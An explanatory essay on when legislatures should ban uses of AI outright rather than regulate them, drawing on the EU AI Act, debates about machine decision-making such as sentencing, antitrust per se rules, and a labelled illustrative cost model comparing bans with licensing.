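# When governments ban uses of AI outright: the criteria, the record and the case of frontier AI

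## What it means to ban a use of AI

A ban on a use of artificial intelligence is a law that forbids people or organisations from doing a certain thing with an AI system, whatever safeguards they offer. Most AI legislation instead allows systems onto the market and imposes duties such as testing, documentation and human oversight. The European Union has both kinds of rule, and a single employer can be subject to both.

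Under the European Parliament and Council's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024), a company may use AI to sort job applications. The Act classes this use as "high-risk", so the employer must follow the instructions of the provider (the party that develops the system and puts it on the market), give a competent person the authority to oversee the system, keep its logs for at least six months and tell applicants that it is being used on them. The same company may not use AI to infer its employees' emotions, except for medical or safety purposes. Testing, oversight and notice do not make it lawful for any other purpose.

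The EU permits AI job screening even though it can cause harm. *AI Challenges for Society and Ethics* (Whittlestone and Clarke, 2022) cites a system Amazon developed to rank candidates, which marked down applicants whose CVs showed they were women. The EU's legislators judged that employers and providers could control such harms, but they did not make that judgement about reading emotions at work.

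A ban can also take effect faster than rules for permitted uses, because it doesn't need technical standards for how to carry out the banned use. The emotion ban has applied since February 2025. The high-risk duties for hiring software were due in August 2026, but in July the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed them to 2 December 2027, largely because technical standards and national authorities were not ready.

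### From no rule to a ban

A legislature that worries about a use of AI has a range of options. For software that ranks job applicants they would look like this:

| Option | What it would mean for applicant-ranking software |
|---|---|
| No specific rule | Employers use it freely, subject to ordinary law on discrimination and data protection |
| Transparency duty | Employers tell applicants that software is ranking them |
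| Mitigation | Employers may use it if they and the provider take measures that reduce the harm, such as testing and human oversight |
| Licensing | Nobody may use it until a public authority has approved the system or the user |
| Moratorium | Nobody may use it until a set date, or until some condition holds, such as proof of accuracy |
| Ban | Nobody may use it, whatever safeguards they offer |

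The EU chose mitigation for hiring software. The provider first identifies the risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and estimates them under normal use and reasonably foreseeable misuse. It then removes the risks it can through design, adds controls for the rest, and gives the employer information and, where appropriate, training. The Act requires that the remaining, or residual, risk "is judged to be acceptable". The provider makes this judgement itself, without approval from an outside body.

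Even this permissive regime has to distinguish between uses. The European Commission's *Employment* guidance page treats a tool that scores CVs and shows recruiters a "top 5" as high-risk, although the recruiters can override it, because in practice they start from its scores. A tool that only schedules the interviews is not subject to the high-risk duties. Any rule that treats one use differently from another therefore involves some of the difficulty in drawing boundaries that people often raise as an objection to bans.

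Risk-based regulation sorts uses by how dangerous they are and matches the strictness of the rule to the danger. Fry (2025), in *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance*, traces its popularity to Britain in the 1990s, when policymakers thought that regulation had begun to hold back industry. Fry takes a list of the regulator's tasks from the legal scholars Julia Black and Robert Baldwin: decide who or what is at risk, decide how much risk is tolerable, assess the risk, sort it into categories and tie the categories to institutions and resources. The AI Act has four categories. It leaves minimal-risk systems alone, requires transparency for limited-risk ones and mitigation for high-risk ones, and in Article 5 prohibits the practices whose risk the legislators called unacceptable.

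"Unacceptable" has two meanings here. The Act defines risk as the probability of harm combined with its severity. On that definition, a practice belongs in the top tier when the best available mitigation would still leave too much risk, and it should move down if mitigation improves. But the legislators also wrote that the banned practices contradict values such as human dignity and equality. An objection on those grounds doesn't depend on an estimate of probability, so a better-tested product would not answer it.

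The ban on emotion recognition in workplaces and schools draws on both kinds of reason. The European Parliament and Council doubted the science, because people express emotions differently across cultures and situations, and even the same person is inconsistent. They also cited the imbalance of power at work and in education, and the intrusiveness of the systems. Power and intrusiveness seem to have mattered more than the doubts about the science, because the Act generally permits emotion recognition elsewhere as a high-risk use, even though a detector that misreads faces in an office will also misread them in a shop.

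The options also overlap. A ban with an exception that a judge must approve each time works much like licensing. A conditional ban is worded as a ban but applies only if stated conditions are met. The 2026 amendment, for example, forbids providers to market AI that makes realistic sexual images of identifiable people without their consent. If a system was not intended for this, however, the ban applies only where such images are a foreseeable result and the provider lacks adequate safeguards. For general image software, the rule therefore works as a duty to mitigate, and providers that fail it may not market their systems.

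### The choices inside a ban

Any ban answers five questions: what it forbids, whom it binds, which exceptions it allows, how long it lasts and who enforces it.

A ban can target a technique, a purpose, a setting, a capability or an outcome, and many bans combine several. The EU's ban on emotion recognition, for example, covers a technique in particular settings. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) uses a coarser scheme of three targets (capabilities, uses and outcomes) and matches each to a kind of enforcement. Banning a capability requires evaluating systems in advance, banning a use requires policing what people do, and banning an outcome relies on incident reports and on liability after the harm. The same study observes that legislatures overwhelmingly regulate the conduct of legal persons, so a classification that separated only the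 behaviour of AI from people's uses of it would put nearly every existing prohibition in one category.

A use ban forbids doing something with AI, while a capability ban forbids building or releasing AI that is able to do it. Because a use ban leaves the tool in circulation, it depends on catching those who misuse it. A capability ban acts before anyone can misuse the tool, but it also takes the tool away from everybody else. Restricting a capability may reduce legitimate use more than it reduces misuse, a problem that Anderljung and Hazell (2023) call the Misuse-Use Tradeoff in *Protecting Society from AI Misuse*. One of their examples is software that predicts new toxins, which a chemist could use to avoid making a poison and a poisoner could use to make one. Anderljung and Hazell think restrictions on capabilities are justified when other measures fall short, the potential harm is high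 and there is a targeted way to intervene. Their restrictions include milder steps than a ban, such as limiting who gets access to a model or filtering its outputs.

Whether developers can restrict a capability in a targeted way is partly an engineering question. In the expert survey *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024), multiple respondents thought that capability restrictions could work against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, while several doubted that developers could isolate one capability from the rest. Some thought restrictions would be less useful against discrimination, which does not depend on advanced capabilities. The EU has so far avoided banning development. In the recitals to the 2026 amendment (the explanatory paragraphs that precede the articles), the European Parliament and Council wrote that the ban on sexual images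 should not stop providers from developing the technical capability to generate images. The ban controls the release and use of a system.

Bans also differ in whom they bind. The EU AI Act's ban on using AI to infer workers' emotions covers both the firm that sells a system for this purpose and the employer that uses it, whom the Act calls the deployer. Its ban on live face identification in public places covers only law enforcement. A shopkeeper who scans customers' faces is subject to data-protection law instead. The Act does not apply to armed forces when they use AI for military purposes.

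Whom a ban protects can determine whether a use is forbidden. According to the law firm CMS's *EU Commission issues guidelines on prohibited AI practices part II*, a call centre that tracks its customers' emotions through their voices falls outside the ban. If the manager uses the same software on the staff, the use is forbidden because the system now infers workers' emotions. A recording of a call contains both voices, so to tell whether the company was breaking the ban, an inspector would have to find out whose emotional data it keeps.

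Exceptions can make a ban tolerable or leave little of it in force. The medical and safety exception to the ban on emotion recognition, for instance, allows a system intended for therapy. Some exceptions require a procedure, such as getting a judge's permission, and how much they allow then depends largely on how readily the judge grants it.

When a moratorium runs out, the legislature must renew it or let it lapse. Article 5 has no end date, but the Act provides for regular review of its list of banned uses, and the 2026 amendment added to that list. The list also changed before the Act was passed. The European Commission's original 2021 proposal did not include the ban on emotion recognition, according to Wolters Kluwer's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace*.

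Last, someone has to enforce the ban. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, written about a year after the prohibitions took effect, describes enforcement powers split among many authorities, including several within a single country. No regulator had by then announced any action under Article 5, which could mean either that companies were complying or that nobody was looking. Regulators also still have to judge individual cases under a ban. *Prohibited practices*, from Germany's network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, advises that applying Article 5 takes a case-by-case assessment. Under a true ban, the regulator assesses whether the conduct falls within the rule. A true ban saves regulators work mainly because they no longer have to decide whether the company's safeguards were good enough.

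### The technologies that bans most often concern

Face recognition software turns a picture of a face into a list of numbers and measures how close two such lists are. If they are closer than a chosen threshold, it reports a match. With a looser threshold, the software finds more of the people its users are looking for but also reports more false matches.

One-to-one matching compares a face with a single stored record to check that the person is who they claim to be. A phone does this when its owner unlocks it with their face. One-to-many matching compares a face with every record in a database to find out who the person is. EU law calls the first biometric verification and the second biometric identification. Identification is "remote" when the person takes no active part in it, typically because a camera captures their face from a distance.

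The same error rate has very different effects when software unlocks a phone and when it searches a crowd. Software that wrongly matches two strangers once in a million comparisons would be excellent for unlocking a phone. But if the police used it to compare each passer-by with a watchlist of 10,000 people, and the errors were independent, an innocent passer-by would have a 1 − (1 − 0.000001)^10,000, or about 1%, chance of triggering at least one false match. A camera that scanned 50,000 people in a day would then wrongly flag roughly 500 of them. These numbers are invented, but in general errors grow with the size of the list and the size of the crowd.

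Identification can be live or after the fact. A live system ("real-time" in the EU's Act) captures a face, compares it and reports the result without significant delay, so that an officer can stop the person in the street. After-the-fact identification ("post" in the Act) uses existing material, such as footage of last week's robbery. The European Parliament and Council banned only live use by police, with exceptions, and set conditions on after-the-fact searches. They reasoned that a live system leaves little time to check a result before somebody acts on it, and may make much of the population feel constantly watched. A system with a short delay still counts as live, because police could otherwise evade the ban by adding one.

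Predictive policing means using data to forecast crime. Place-based systems use the times and locations of past offences to forecast where crime will happen, and mark the streets or blocks where patrols should go. Person-based systems score individuals on how likely they are to offend or reoffend. The AI Act bans person-based systems when the forecast rests solely on profiling someone or on their personality traits. Its recitals list nationality, number of children, level of debt and type of car as examples of such characteristics. The Act does not ban software that helps a human assess a suspect against whom there are already verifiable facts.

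Each of these technologies has a fairly definite job, so a use ban has a clear target. A general-purpose AI model, by contrast, can do many different tasks, and other companies can build it into many different products. The models behind chatbots like ChatGPT and Claude are familiar examples, and the most advanced general-purpose models are called frontier AI. The same model may rank CVs for an employer and help a student with chemistry, and its provider may never learn of a forbidden use. Legislators can therefore hold the user responsible instead of the provider (a use ban), require the provider to block the forbidden use (a conditional ban), or forbid the model itself if it is dangerous enough (a capability ban).

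### Principled and workable

We can ask whether each of these rules is principled and whether it is workable. A ban is principled if there is a good reason to forbid the use instead of controlling it, and if that reason applies to what the ban forbids but not equally well to things the law allows. A ban is workable if people can tell what is forbidden, someone can detect breaches, and the rule does not prevent too much legitimate use.

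A ban can be easy to enforce but very hard to justify, as a ban on every camera in a city would be. The ban on emotion recognition is well justified, at least as a limit on employers' power over workers, but it is hard to enforce. An inspector in a call centre would have to establish whether the software was analysing the worker's voice or the customer's.

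## Whether some decisions should never be given to a machine

Most arguments for banning a use of AI start from the harm it is likely to do. Some critics argue instead that a machine should not do certain tasks, however well it does them. If they are right, a legislature would have reason to ban those uses with no end date.

### Two objections from 1976

In the mid-1960s Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote ELIZA, a program that could play a psychotherapist. It looked for keywords in what people typed and turned their statements back into questions. According to *The Limits of Computation*, Weizenbaum was startled by how quickly people became emotionally involved with the program. In his book *Computer Power and Human Reason* (1976) he granted that computers could make judicial decisions and psychiatric judgements, and might even get some right. But he argued that they "ought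 not be given such tasks", because they would decide "on bases no human being should be willing to accept".

Weizenbaum objected to two kinds of application. One puts a computer in place of a human function that requires "interpersonal respect, understanding, and love". Therapy is an obvious example, and chatbots have since made it a practical one. Weizenbaum thought that judging was another. The other kind has "irreversible and not entirely foreseeable side effects". His example, as Downes notes, was automatic speech recognition. He had already asked in *On the Impact of the Computer on Society* (1972) whether it would mainly be used to spy on private communications.

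The objection to unforeseeable effects would forbid too much, including speech recognition, which people now use to dictate letters and to produce captions for deaf people. *Review of Joseph Weizenbaum's Computer Power and Human Reason* (Buchanan, 1976) pointed out that almost any research interesting enough to find an application would have unforeseeable side effects. *Schlecht gealtert* ("aged badly"; Sarasin, 2022) reports a different complaint from the novelist Stanisław Lem, that the danger lay in the world's power structures and not in the technology. A government that wants to listen to phone calls will still want to without speech recognition. But it would have to hire people to listen, and they would get through far fewer calls, so Lem's point doesn't show that the technology is harmless. The objection to unforeseeable effects is an argument about harm, so it no longer applies if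 a small trial can reveal the effects and the authorities can undo them.

Weizenbaum's objection about respect and understanding doesn't depend on the consequences of using computers. In Buchanan's reconstruction, it is wrong to treat people as less than whole persons, and computers can never fully understand human problems because some human experience cannot be put into language, so it is wrong to have computers do work that calls for understanding and empathy. Buchanan doubted the first premise, since people sometimes want to be treated anonymously, for example when they vote. Weizenbaum himself said that his judgements had moral force only for him. That may be enough for a scientist choosing what to work on, but a legislature needs reasons it can give to people whose moral judgements differ.

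### Competence and its limits

The philosopher James Moor responded to the premise that computers cannot understand human problems in *Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?* (1979). He argued that how good a computer is at an intellectual task is essentially an empirical matter. We can judge it by its record alone when the standards are clear, as in picking the winner of a horse race. When the standards are fuzzy, as in grading essays, we can't simply count correct answers, so we also have to look at the reasons it gives. Moor's example was MYCIN, a program that recommended drugs for bacterial infections and could list the rules behind its advice. In a preliminary evaluation, experts found 75% of its recommendations acceptable.

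Weizenbaum had also called computers outsiders to human affairs. Moor answered that a visiting doctor may be an outsider and still know more medicine than anyone in the village. He thought we should hand over decisions when doing so serves our goals better. If computers drove cars more safely than people, and accidents rose sharply whenever people took back control, he thought there would be a persuasive case even for not letting people do so.

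Moor's one exception was that computers should never decide our basic goals and values, or how to rank them. We judge every other decision by those goals, so we would have nothing by which to judge a computer's choice of them. Johnson (2025), in *Moor's 'Are There Decisions Computers Should Never Make?'*, replies that we cannot keep computers out of such choices, because values are part of how they make decisions. An example from Susienka's *Bearing the Moral Weight* shows how this happens. A bank may tune its credit software to avoid risky borrowers, even if that means turning away some people who would have repaid. The software then ranks the bank's losses above those applicants' interests every time it runs. Moor's exception can survive this objection if we read it as a duty on people to find out what trade-offs a system makes and decide whether to accept them. Read that way, it requires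 oversight but rules out very few uses.

### A sentence set by a machine

Suppose two burglars commit the same offence and have the same record. One judge sentences the first to 18 months in prison, and another sentences the second to four years. A computer system would give both 30 months, and tests have shown that it is more consistent than judges in general. Should a court let the system set the sentence?

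Consistency is only part of competence, since a system that gave every burglar ten years would be perfectly consistent. Because the standards for a good sentence are fuzzy, Moor would also want to examine the system's reasons. His exception would leave people to decide how much punishment should aim at deterrence and how much at rehabilitation. If the system met all these conditions, Moor would have no objection left in principle. Weizenbaum still would, and more recent writers have tried to define his objection precisely.

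### Dignity

Susienka, a philosopher writing in 2026, argues that a criminal sentence chosen by a machine can degrade the defendant even if human experts would have chosen the same one. Judges and doctors have duties to the particular people they decide about. When a decision will change someone's life, respect for that person requires a decision-maker who understands what it will mean for them and takes responsibility for it. Susienka calls this bearing the moral weight, and she thinks AI cannot do it because it has no self-consciousness and does not share human vulnerability. Opponents of autonomous weapons make a similar argument about decisions to kill.

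*The Right to be an Exception to a Data-Driven Rule* (2022) describes respect in this sense as deliberation that weighs a person's unique circumstances, whether or not the decision is lenient.

The burglar with the harsh judge might well object to spending an extra 18 months in prison in return for recognition by a human being, and a tired judge with thirty cases that day may not have given him that recognition. Susienka replies that treating everyone the same is not yet recognising each of them as a person. *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans* (Solove and Matsumi, 2023) also argues that human flaws aren't enough reason to hand decisions to machines, because decisions about people involve special emotional and moral considerations. These replies make it plausible that something is lost when a machine passes sentence, but they don't establish that avoiding the loss justifies an extra 18 months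 in prison.

The argument's scope is also unclear. It covers long prison sentences and refusals of life-saving treatment, and presumably not parking fines. Regulators would need a test for the cases in between, and *Normative Challenges of Risk Regulation of Artificial Intelligence and Automated Decision-Making* (2022) notes that nobody has worked out how to apply the concept of dignity when assessing the risks of automated decisions. Susienka would settle the boundaries through public deliberation.

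This argument also falls short of justifying a ban. If the machine wrongs the defendant, the defendant should be able to waive the objection, and the second burglar would probably be glad to. That supports a right to a human judge, which each defendant could use or give up. But defendants who expect a lenient judge will then choose the judge, and much of the system's consistency will disappear.

Susienka also argues that judges and citizens lose something when they hand decisions about punishment to a machine, because having to punish a person in front of them keeps them asking whether the punishment is right. A defendant's consent would not remove this objection, and it could support an outright ban. But it rests partly on a prediction that judges and citizens would stop asking, and Susienka draws it mainly from political philosophy, without evidence from courts that have tried handing over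 such decisions.

### Someone to answer for the decision

A second modern argument, which Weizenbaum anticipated, concerns responsibility. He described large military programs whose original programmers had mostly left by the time the programs came into use. No single person understood these programs any longer, so nobody was responsible for "what the machine says", and people had no basis for challenging it.

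In the burglars' case, the argument is that the state may lock someone up only if somebody can give the reasons and answer for a mistake. The system can't answer for anything; as Moor put it, "One cannot sue a computer." If the judge doesn't understand how the system reached 30 months, the judge can't give the reasons either, so nobody can properly answer for the sentence.

One objection is that the law can hold someone responsible for a machine's decision. Companies already pay for defects in machines that cannot be sued, and a state could compensate people wrongly imprisoned because of its software. Moor held that people who delegate a decision to a computer remain responsible for checking that it is competent. Buchanan added that a program is less dangerous if it can show its reasoning and users can question its assumptions.

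Defenders of the argument can reply that compensation is no substitute for reasons, and that the person held legally responsible may have little control. Susienka quotes a Council of Europe report in which Karen Yeung calls such people "moral crumple zones", because they take the blame as a car's crumple zone takes the force of a crash. Explanations can also mislead. MYCIN listed the rules it had applied, whereas a language model can write fluent reasons that had little to do with its answer.

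Even so, this argument forbids much less than the one from dignity. It rules out sentencing by a system that nobody can explain or correct, but not by one whose real reasons the defendant can read and an appeal court can overturn, so it justifies a conditional ban at most. Kaminski and Urban (2021), in *The Right to Contest AI*, accordingly propose giving individuals a right to challenge AI decisions. EU law has moved in the same direction. After a mobile phone company in Austria refused a customer a contract because of an automated credit assessment, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that the customer was entitled to an explanation good enough to let them understand and challenge the decision (*Automated credit assessment*, 2025).

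### The right to a human decision

Other writers and some legislators go further and claim a right to have a human decide. They argue that important decisions about people should be accurate, come with reasons and take account of the individual, that the people affected should be heard, and that only a human can ensure all this. *A Right to a Human Decision* (Huq 2020) retells the story of Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who failed an automated background check for housing assistance. The check had flagged her in error, and the mistake came to light only when a conscientious official looked into it.

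Huq doubts that such cases add up to a general right to a human decision. He examines four possible grounds for one and finds that none supports it in general: accuracy across the population, the individual's interest in taking part and receiving reasons, the quality of the state's own reasoning, and harm to society at large. Human minds are opaque too, and humans are sometimes worse at the job. Flint, Michigan, had a highly effective machine-learning tool for finding defective water pipes but dropped it under community pressure, and the human choices that followed had a far lower hit rate. Huq would replace the right to a human decision with a right to "a well-calibrated machine decision" that people could enforce in court. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* describes his position more broadly, as a right to better decisions from humans or machines.

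Someone who wants a human judge can accept most of Huq's criticism. There is a correct answer to whether a pipe is defective and to whether a burglar will reoffend, although we learn the second only later. But there is no correct answer for a machine to match when the question is how long the burglar deserves to spend in prison. The criticism therefore leaves room for a narrower right to a human decision, which would cover decisions about what people deserve.

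The best-known legal version of this idea is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data-protection law. It gives people "the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. This is a conditional ban with large exceptions. An organisation may automate the decision if a contract with the person makes this necessary, if a law authorises it or if the person explicitly consents. A company's own legitimate interests are not enough, as Helbing explains in *CJEU, judgment of 7 December 2023, C-634/21, SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)*. If the organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can still ask for a human to step in.

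It would not help our burglars, because the EU has separate data-protection rules for criminal justice. Huq cites a US case, *State v. Loomis*, in which the Wisconsin Supreme Court held in 2016 that a risk score may not be "the determinative factor" in deciding whether an offender can live safely under supervision in the community. A judge may look at the score but still has to make the decision.

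In *The Right to a Human Decision*, Adam-Prassl (2026) concludes that after eight years in force, the right has failed to achieve its aims, including accuracy and dignity, and that the law needs other ways to foster human agency. Much of the difficulty comes from the word "solely" in the law's wording.

### When a human signs

It isn't obvious that a human has decided when a judge reads the system's proposal of 30 months and signs it. In 2023 the EU's Court of Justice answered a similar question about SCHUFA, a German agency that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts. Lenders, not SCHUFA, decide whether to offer a contract. But the court ruled that producing the score is an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it, as Matheson's *CJEU Delivers Important Decision on Automated Decision-making Under the GDPR* reports. Both SCHUFA and the lender therefore have to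 comply with Article 22, according to Boardman's *CJEU confirms preparatory acts can be automated individual decisions*. The rule still applies when a human makes the final decision, if that human mostly follows the score. How good the human's review must be is less clear, and Tech Policy Press' *Human in the Loop Systems Are No Panacea for AI Accountability* finds no guidance on it in the law.

AUSPUBLAW's *Reason Giving Without Reasoners* (2025) describes a plan in Nevada to use AI to draft rulings on unemployment benefits, cutting the work from three hours to five minutes. The software would analyse the hearing transcript and the evidence and recommend an outcome. A human referee would sign the ruling or, if they disagreed, revise it, and the agency would then investigate the discrepancy. Five minutes is hardly enough to read a transcript, and the referee has an incentive to avoid an investigation.

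If a judge simply signed the sentence a system recommended, the objection from dignity would still stand, because nobody would have weighed what the sentence meant for the defendant. The defendant would have someone to blame, but the judge could defend the sentence on appeal only by repeating the system's reasons. Approval starts to meet the objections from dignity and accountability only when the judge has the time, information and authority to reach a different sentence, and a review of that kind takes most of the time the system was meant to save.

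A law that banned machine sentencing but required only a judge's signature on the sentence would therefore change very little. A legislature could instead require judges to write down a provisional sentence, with reasons, before they see the system's. A harsh judge would then have to explain why a burglar should serve four years when similar burglars serve 30 months. Sentencing would gain much of the system's consistency, and judges would still have to decide each sentence themselves.

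## When a ban does better than case-by-case control

A legislature may have reason to forbid giving a task to a machine even if it sees nothing wrong with doing so in principle. Judging each system on its merits costs money and sometimes goes wrong, and the mistakes may do more damage than a ban would. This argument, unlike the one from dignity, depends on facts that can change.

An insurer might use software that estimates from people's voices whether they are lying when they phone in a claim. Some versions might catch fraud and keep premiums down, while others would mark nervous people as liars. A legislature could ban all of them or set up an agency to examine each one and license those that work.

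### Rules and standards

A speed limit is a rule, and a duty to drive at a reasonable speed is a standard. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, explained that lawmakers decide what a rule requires before anyone acts, whereas a court decides what a standard required afterwards. Writing a rule usually takes more work, because somebody has to find out in advance which speeds are safe. But a standard is harder to use, because every driver has to guess what is reasonable and every court has to work it out again. The more often a question comes up, the stronger the case for settling it with a rule.

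A ban on voice lie detectors would be a rule, because an insurer would only need to know whether its software was one. The EU's requirement that a high-risk system's residual risk be "acceptable" is, by contrast, a standard.

A vague ban still requires case-by-case judgment. If a law forbids "manipulative" AI, courts have to decide what counts as manipulation, and Whittlestone and Clarke point out that such terms are hard to apply. People subject to the law face the severity of a ban but are as unsure of what it forbids as they would be under a standard. Kaplow also separated the choice between rules and standards from the question of how detailed a law should be. Simple rules are largely to blame for the problem critics often raise, that rules forbid too much or too little. A rule with many exceptions fits the cases better but is harder to follow.

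### What competition law learned from price-fixing

American courts have chosen between bans and case-by-case judgement for more than a century. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids every agreement "in restraint of trade". Read literally, that would cover many ordinary contracts, so judges usually ask whether an agreement restrains competition unreasonably, looking at the business, its market power and the agreement's effects. Lawyers call this the "rule of reason", although in Kaplow's terms it is a standard. But judges treat a few practices, such as price-fixing between competitors, as illegal per se. Once a plaintiff proves that competitors fixed prices, the court won't consider evidence that the agreement did some good.

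In *Arizona v. Maricopa County Medical Society* (1982), the U.S. Supreme Court held an agreement among doctors illegal without a full inquiry into its effects. About 1,750 doctors, some 70% of those practising in an Arizona county, belonged to a foundation whose members voted on the maximum fees they would charge patients with approved insurance. The doctors argued that the caps had saved patients and insurers millions of dollars. The Court had to accept their version of the disputed facts at that stage of the case, but it still ruled against them by four votes to three. It reasoned that a full inquiry is long and expensive, that judges often lack the expertise to predict a practice's effects, and that the answer in one case gives little guidance for the next. It accepted that it would sometimes strike down agreements that "a fullblown inquiry might have proved to be reasonable".

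Twenty-five years later, the U.S. Supreme Court set out the limits of this approach in *Leegin Creative Leather Products, Inc. v. PSKS, Inc.* (2007). Leegin, a maker of fashion accessories, had stopped supplying a Texas shop that sold its goods at a discount. A 1911 precedent made it illegal per se for a manufacturer to agree on minimum prices with retailers, so the trial judge refused to hear an economist on the benefits of the policy, and the shop won nearly $4 million. The Supreme Court overturned the precedent by five votes to four, because minimum prices can also help customers, for instance by giving shops the means to offer better service. It held that courts should ban a practice per se only after considerable experience with it, and only if they are confident that they would condemn it in all or almost all cases. Savings in legal costs are not enough to justify a ban, since a ban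 that blocks useful conduct also does harm. The Court had adopted the 1911 ban with little experience of such agreements, and it lasted 96 years. Manufacturers found wasteful ways around it, such as discussing prices with their retailers only through lawyers.

Woodcock (2021), in *The Hidden Rules of a Modest Antitrust*, replies that the Court has ignored the enforcers' budgets. An agency cannot study the effects of every suspicious practice, so when courts replace a ban with a case-by-case test, it brings fewer cases and most of the conduct goes unexamined. In 1972 the US Justice Department's Antitrust Division opened 20 investigations into monopolisation and filed 13 cases. In the five years to 2019 it averaged two investigations a year and filed no cases. Enforcers' views about which conduct does harm also changed over that period, so these figures can't show how much of the decline came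 from the new test. But Woodcock's argument is plausible, and shifting the burden of proof to companies would not remove the problem, because the agency would still have to find the cases worth bringing.

The same problem could arise under any AI law that relies on inspecting systems already in use. Under licensing, by contrast, a use that nobody has examined stays off the market, so a shortage of examiners delays good systems but doesn't let harmful ones through. *Regulating Chatbot Output via Inter-Informational Competition* (2024) describes licensing and prohibition as closely related, and argues that licensing can even be worse because few newcomers can meet a rigid standard for approval, leaving established companies with less competition. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) is more favourable to licensing but would still reserve it for the highest-risk activities, where other approaches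 look inadequate.

### A simple model

The model below is an illustration, and its numbers are invented. It compares a licensing body with a ban.

Suppose a share p of the proposed uses of some technology is harmful, and each of these does harm H if it goes ahead. Every other use brings a benefit B. The licensing body wrongly blocks a share a of the good uses and wrongly passes a share b of the harmful ones, and each application costs C to examine. On average, then, an application under licensing is worth (1 − p)(1 − a)B − pbH − C. A ban that everyone obeys brings no benefit and no harm, so its value is zero. The ban does better when

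pbH + C > (1 − p)(1 − a)B

that is, when the harm that slips through, plus the cost of looking, exceeds the benefit of the good uses that the body lets through.

Suppose 20% of voice lie detectors are harmful (p = 0.2), with H = 100, B = 10 and C = 1, and the body wrongly blocks 10% of the good ones (a = 0.1). The right-hand side is then 7.2. If the body approves 10% of the harmful ones (b = 0.1), the left-hand side is 3 and licensing is better. If it approves half of them, the left-hand side is 11 and the ban is better. The two policies break even at b = 0.31.

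If the honest insurers obey the ban but 20% of the harmful uses continue, the ban's value falls from zero to −4. Licensing with the careless body is worth −3.8, so this much evasion makes licensing the better choice.

This reversal depends on an assumption that is easy to miss, which is that the people who ignore the ban would have applied for a licence. If the same 20% ignore the licensing law as well, the ban wins again:

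| Policy | Value per use if reviewers pass 10% of harmful uses | Value per use if reviewers pass 50% |
|---|---|---|
| No rule | −12 | −12 |
| Agency reviews one use in ten and the rest go ahead | −10.4 | −11.2 |
| Licensing that everyone obeys | 4.2 | −3.8 |
| Licensing that 20% of harmful users ignore | 0.6 | −5.8 |
| Ban that everyone obeys | 0 | 0 |
| Ban that 20% of harmful users ignore | −4 | −4 |

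Evasion therefore counts against a ban only to the extent that licensing would bring the evaders under control. Licensing might control careless insurers, who would probably accept a test in return for permission. But a swindler who uses the software to pick gullible victims would ignore a licensing law as well as a ban. The second row of the table shows Woodcock's point that even a very accurate agency does little good if it can examine only a tenth of what happens.

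If everyone obeys, a ban does better than the careless reviewers once about 14% of uses are harmful, and better than the accurate ones once about 42% are. If a harmful use did only as much damage as a good one did good (H = 10), the threshold with accurate reviewers would be 80%. That is close to the Supreme Court's requirement that a practice be harmful in almost all cases. So the Court's test makes sense for commercial agreements whose harms and benefits are of similar size, but it would be too strict where a few uses are disastrous and reviewers often fail to spot them.

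The model is a version of what competition lawyers call the error-cost framework. Easterbrook's *The Limits of Antitrust* (1984) set out its basic components. The framework favours neither side, but the people who supply the numbers may. Baker's *Taking the Error Out of Error Cost Analysis* (2015) argues that antitrust conservatives overstate how often courts condemn harmless conduct and understate how often they allow harmful conduct. Supporters of AI bans could make the opposite mistake by counting every wrongful refusal of a claim and none of the frauds the software would have caught.

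### Criteria for a ban

A legislature will rarely know these quantities, but it can ask about each. It also needs to ask about some things the model leaves out.

The more severe the harm, the more damage each mistake by the reviewers does. Whether anyone can undo the harm matters nearly as much as its severity. An insurer can pay a wrongly refused claim with interest, but nobody can give back years spent in prison or recall a leaked database of voice recordings. Mistaken bans can be hard to reverse too. As Woodcock describes it, the Chicago School of antitrust, which distrusts intervention, argues that new technology eventually erodes a monopoly that courts wrongly tolerate, whereas a wrongful ban could deprive society of an important innovation. Where the harm from a use is permanent and the legislature can easily repeal its ban, the same reasoning favors a ban.

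A second criterion is residual risk, the risk that remains after mitigation, since a legislature could require mitigation instead of a ban. Only mitigation that companies will really carry out should count. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* surveyed 76 experts, who judged most of its 27 measures effective, but the survey assumed that the law would require these measures, companies would execute them well and competent regulators would oversee them.

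Nobody can yet estimate the residual risk of the most advanced systems with much confidence. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, drew on a workshop with 22 experts, mainly about catastrophic misuse. They explain that nuclear engineers can list the ways a reactor might fail and assign a probability to each step, but that a general-purpose system can fail in ways nobody listed. A benchmark may show that a model can help with a cyberattack, but not how many attackers would use the model, how well their targets would defend themselves or how much a safeguard would reduce the damage. A legislature that decides on the basis of residual risk may therefore be relying on a guess, whether it bans the use or permits it.

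A ban gives up only the advantage that the banned use has over the next best method. If investigators who check receipts catch nearly as many frauds as the voice software would, a ban on the software gives up little. But the substitute may also cause harm. Insurers who can't analyse voices might search claimants' social media accounts instead, so the legislature should compare the software with what insurers would actually do without it.

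Banning a method that doesn't work at all gives up almost no benefit. Psychologists have found no vocal sign that reliably separates liars from nervous people telling the truth, so most voice lie detectors may be among the harmful products. Doubts about scientific validity also make licensing less reliable, because reviewers need a trustworthy measure of success. Such a measure is especially hard to find for predictive policing, because the forecasts can influence the crime records that reviewers would check them against. But invalidity alone supports banning a product only until its provider proves that it works.

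An accurate system can become more dangerous through function creep, its spread from an approved purpose to others. Suppose an agency licenses the voice software to select claims for a second look. Two years later an insurer uses it to refuse claims outright, and a welfare office buys it to question benefit recipients. The agency examined neither use. It can attach conditions to the licence, but then it has to keep checking that users follow them. A ban is most useful before organisations have bought the equipment and trained staff, because after that each new use costs them very little. Since almost any tool could spread this way, supporters of a ban should show that somebody wants the further use and that little would prevent it.

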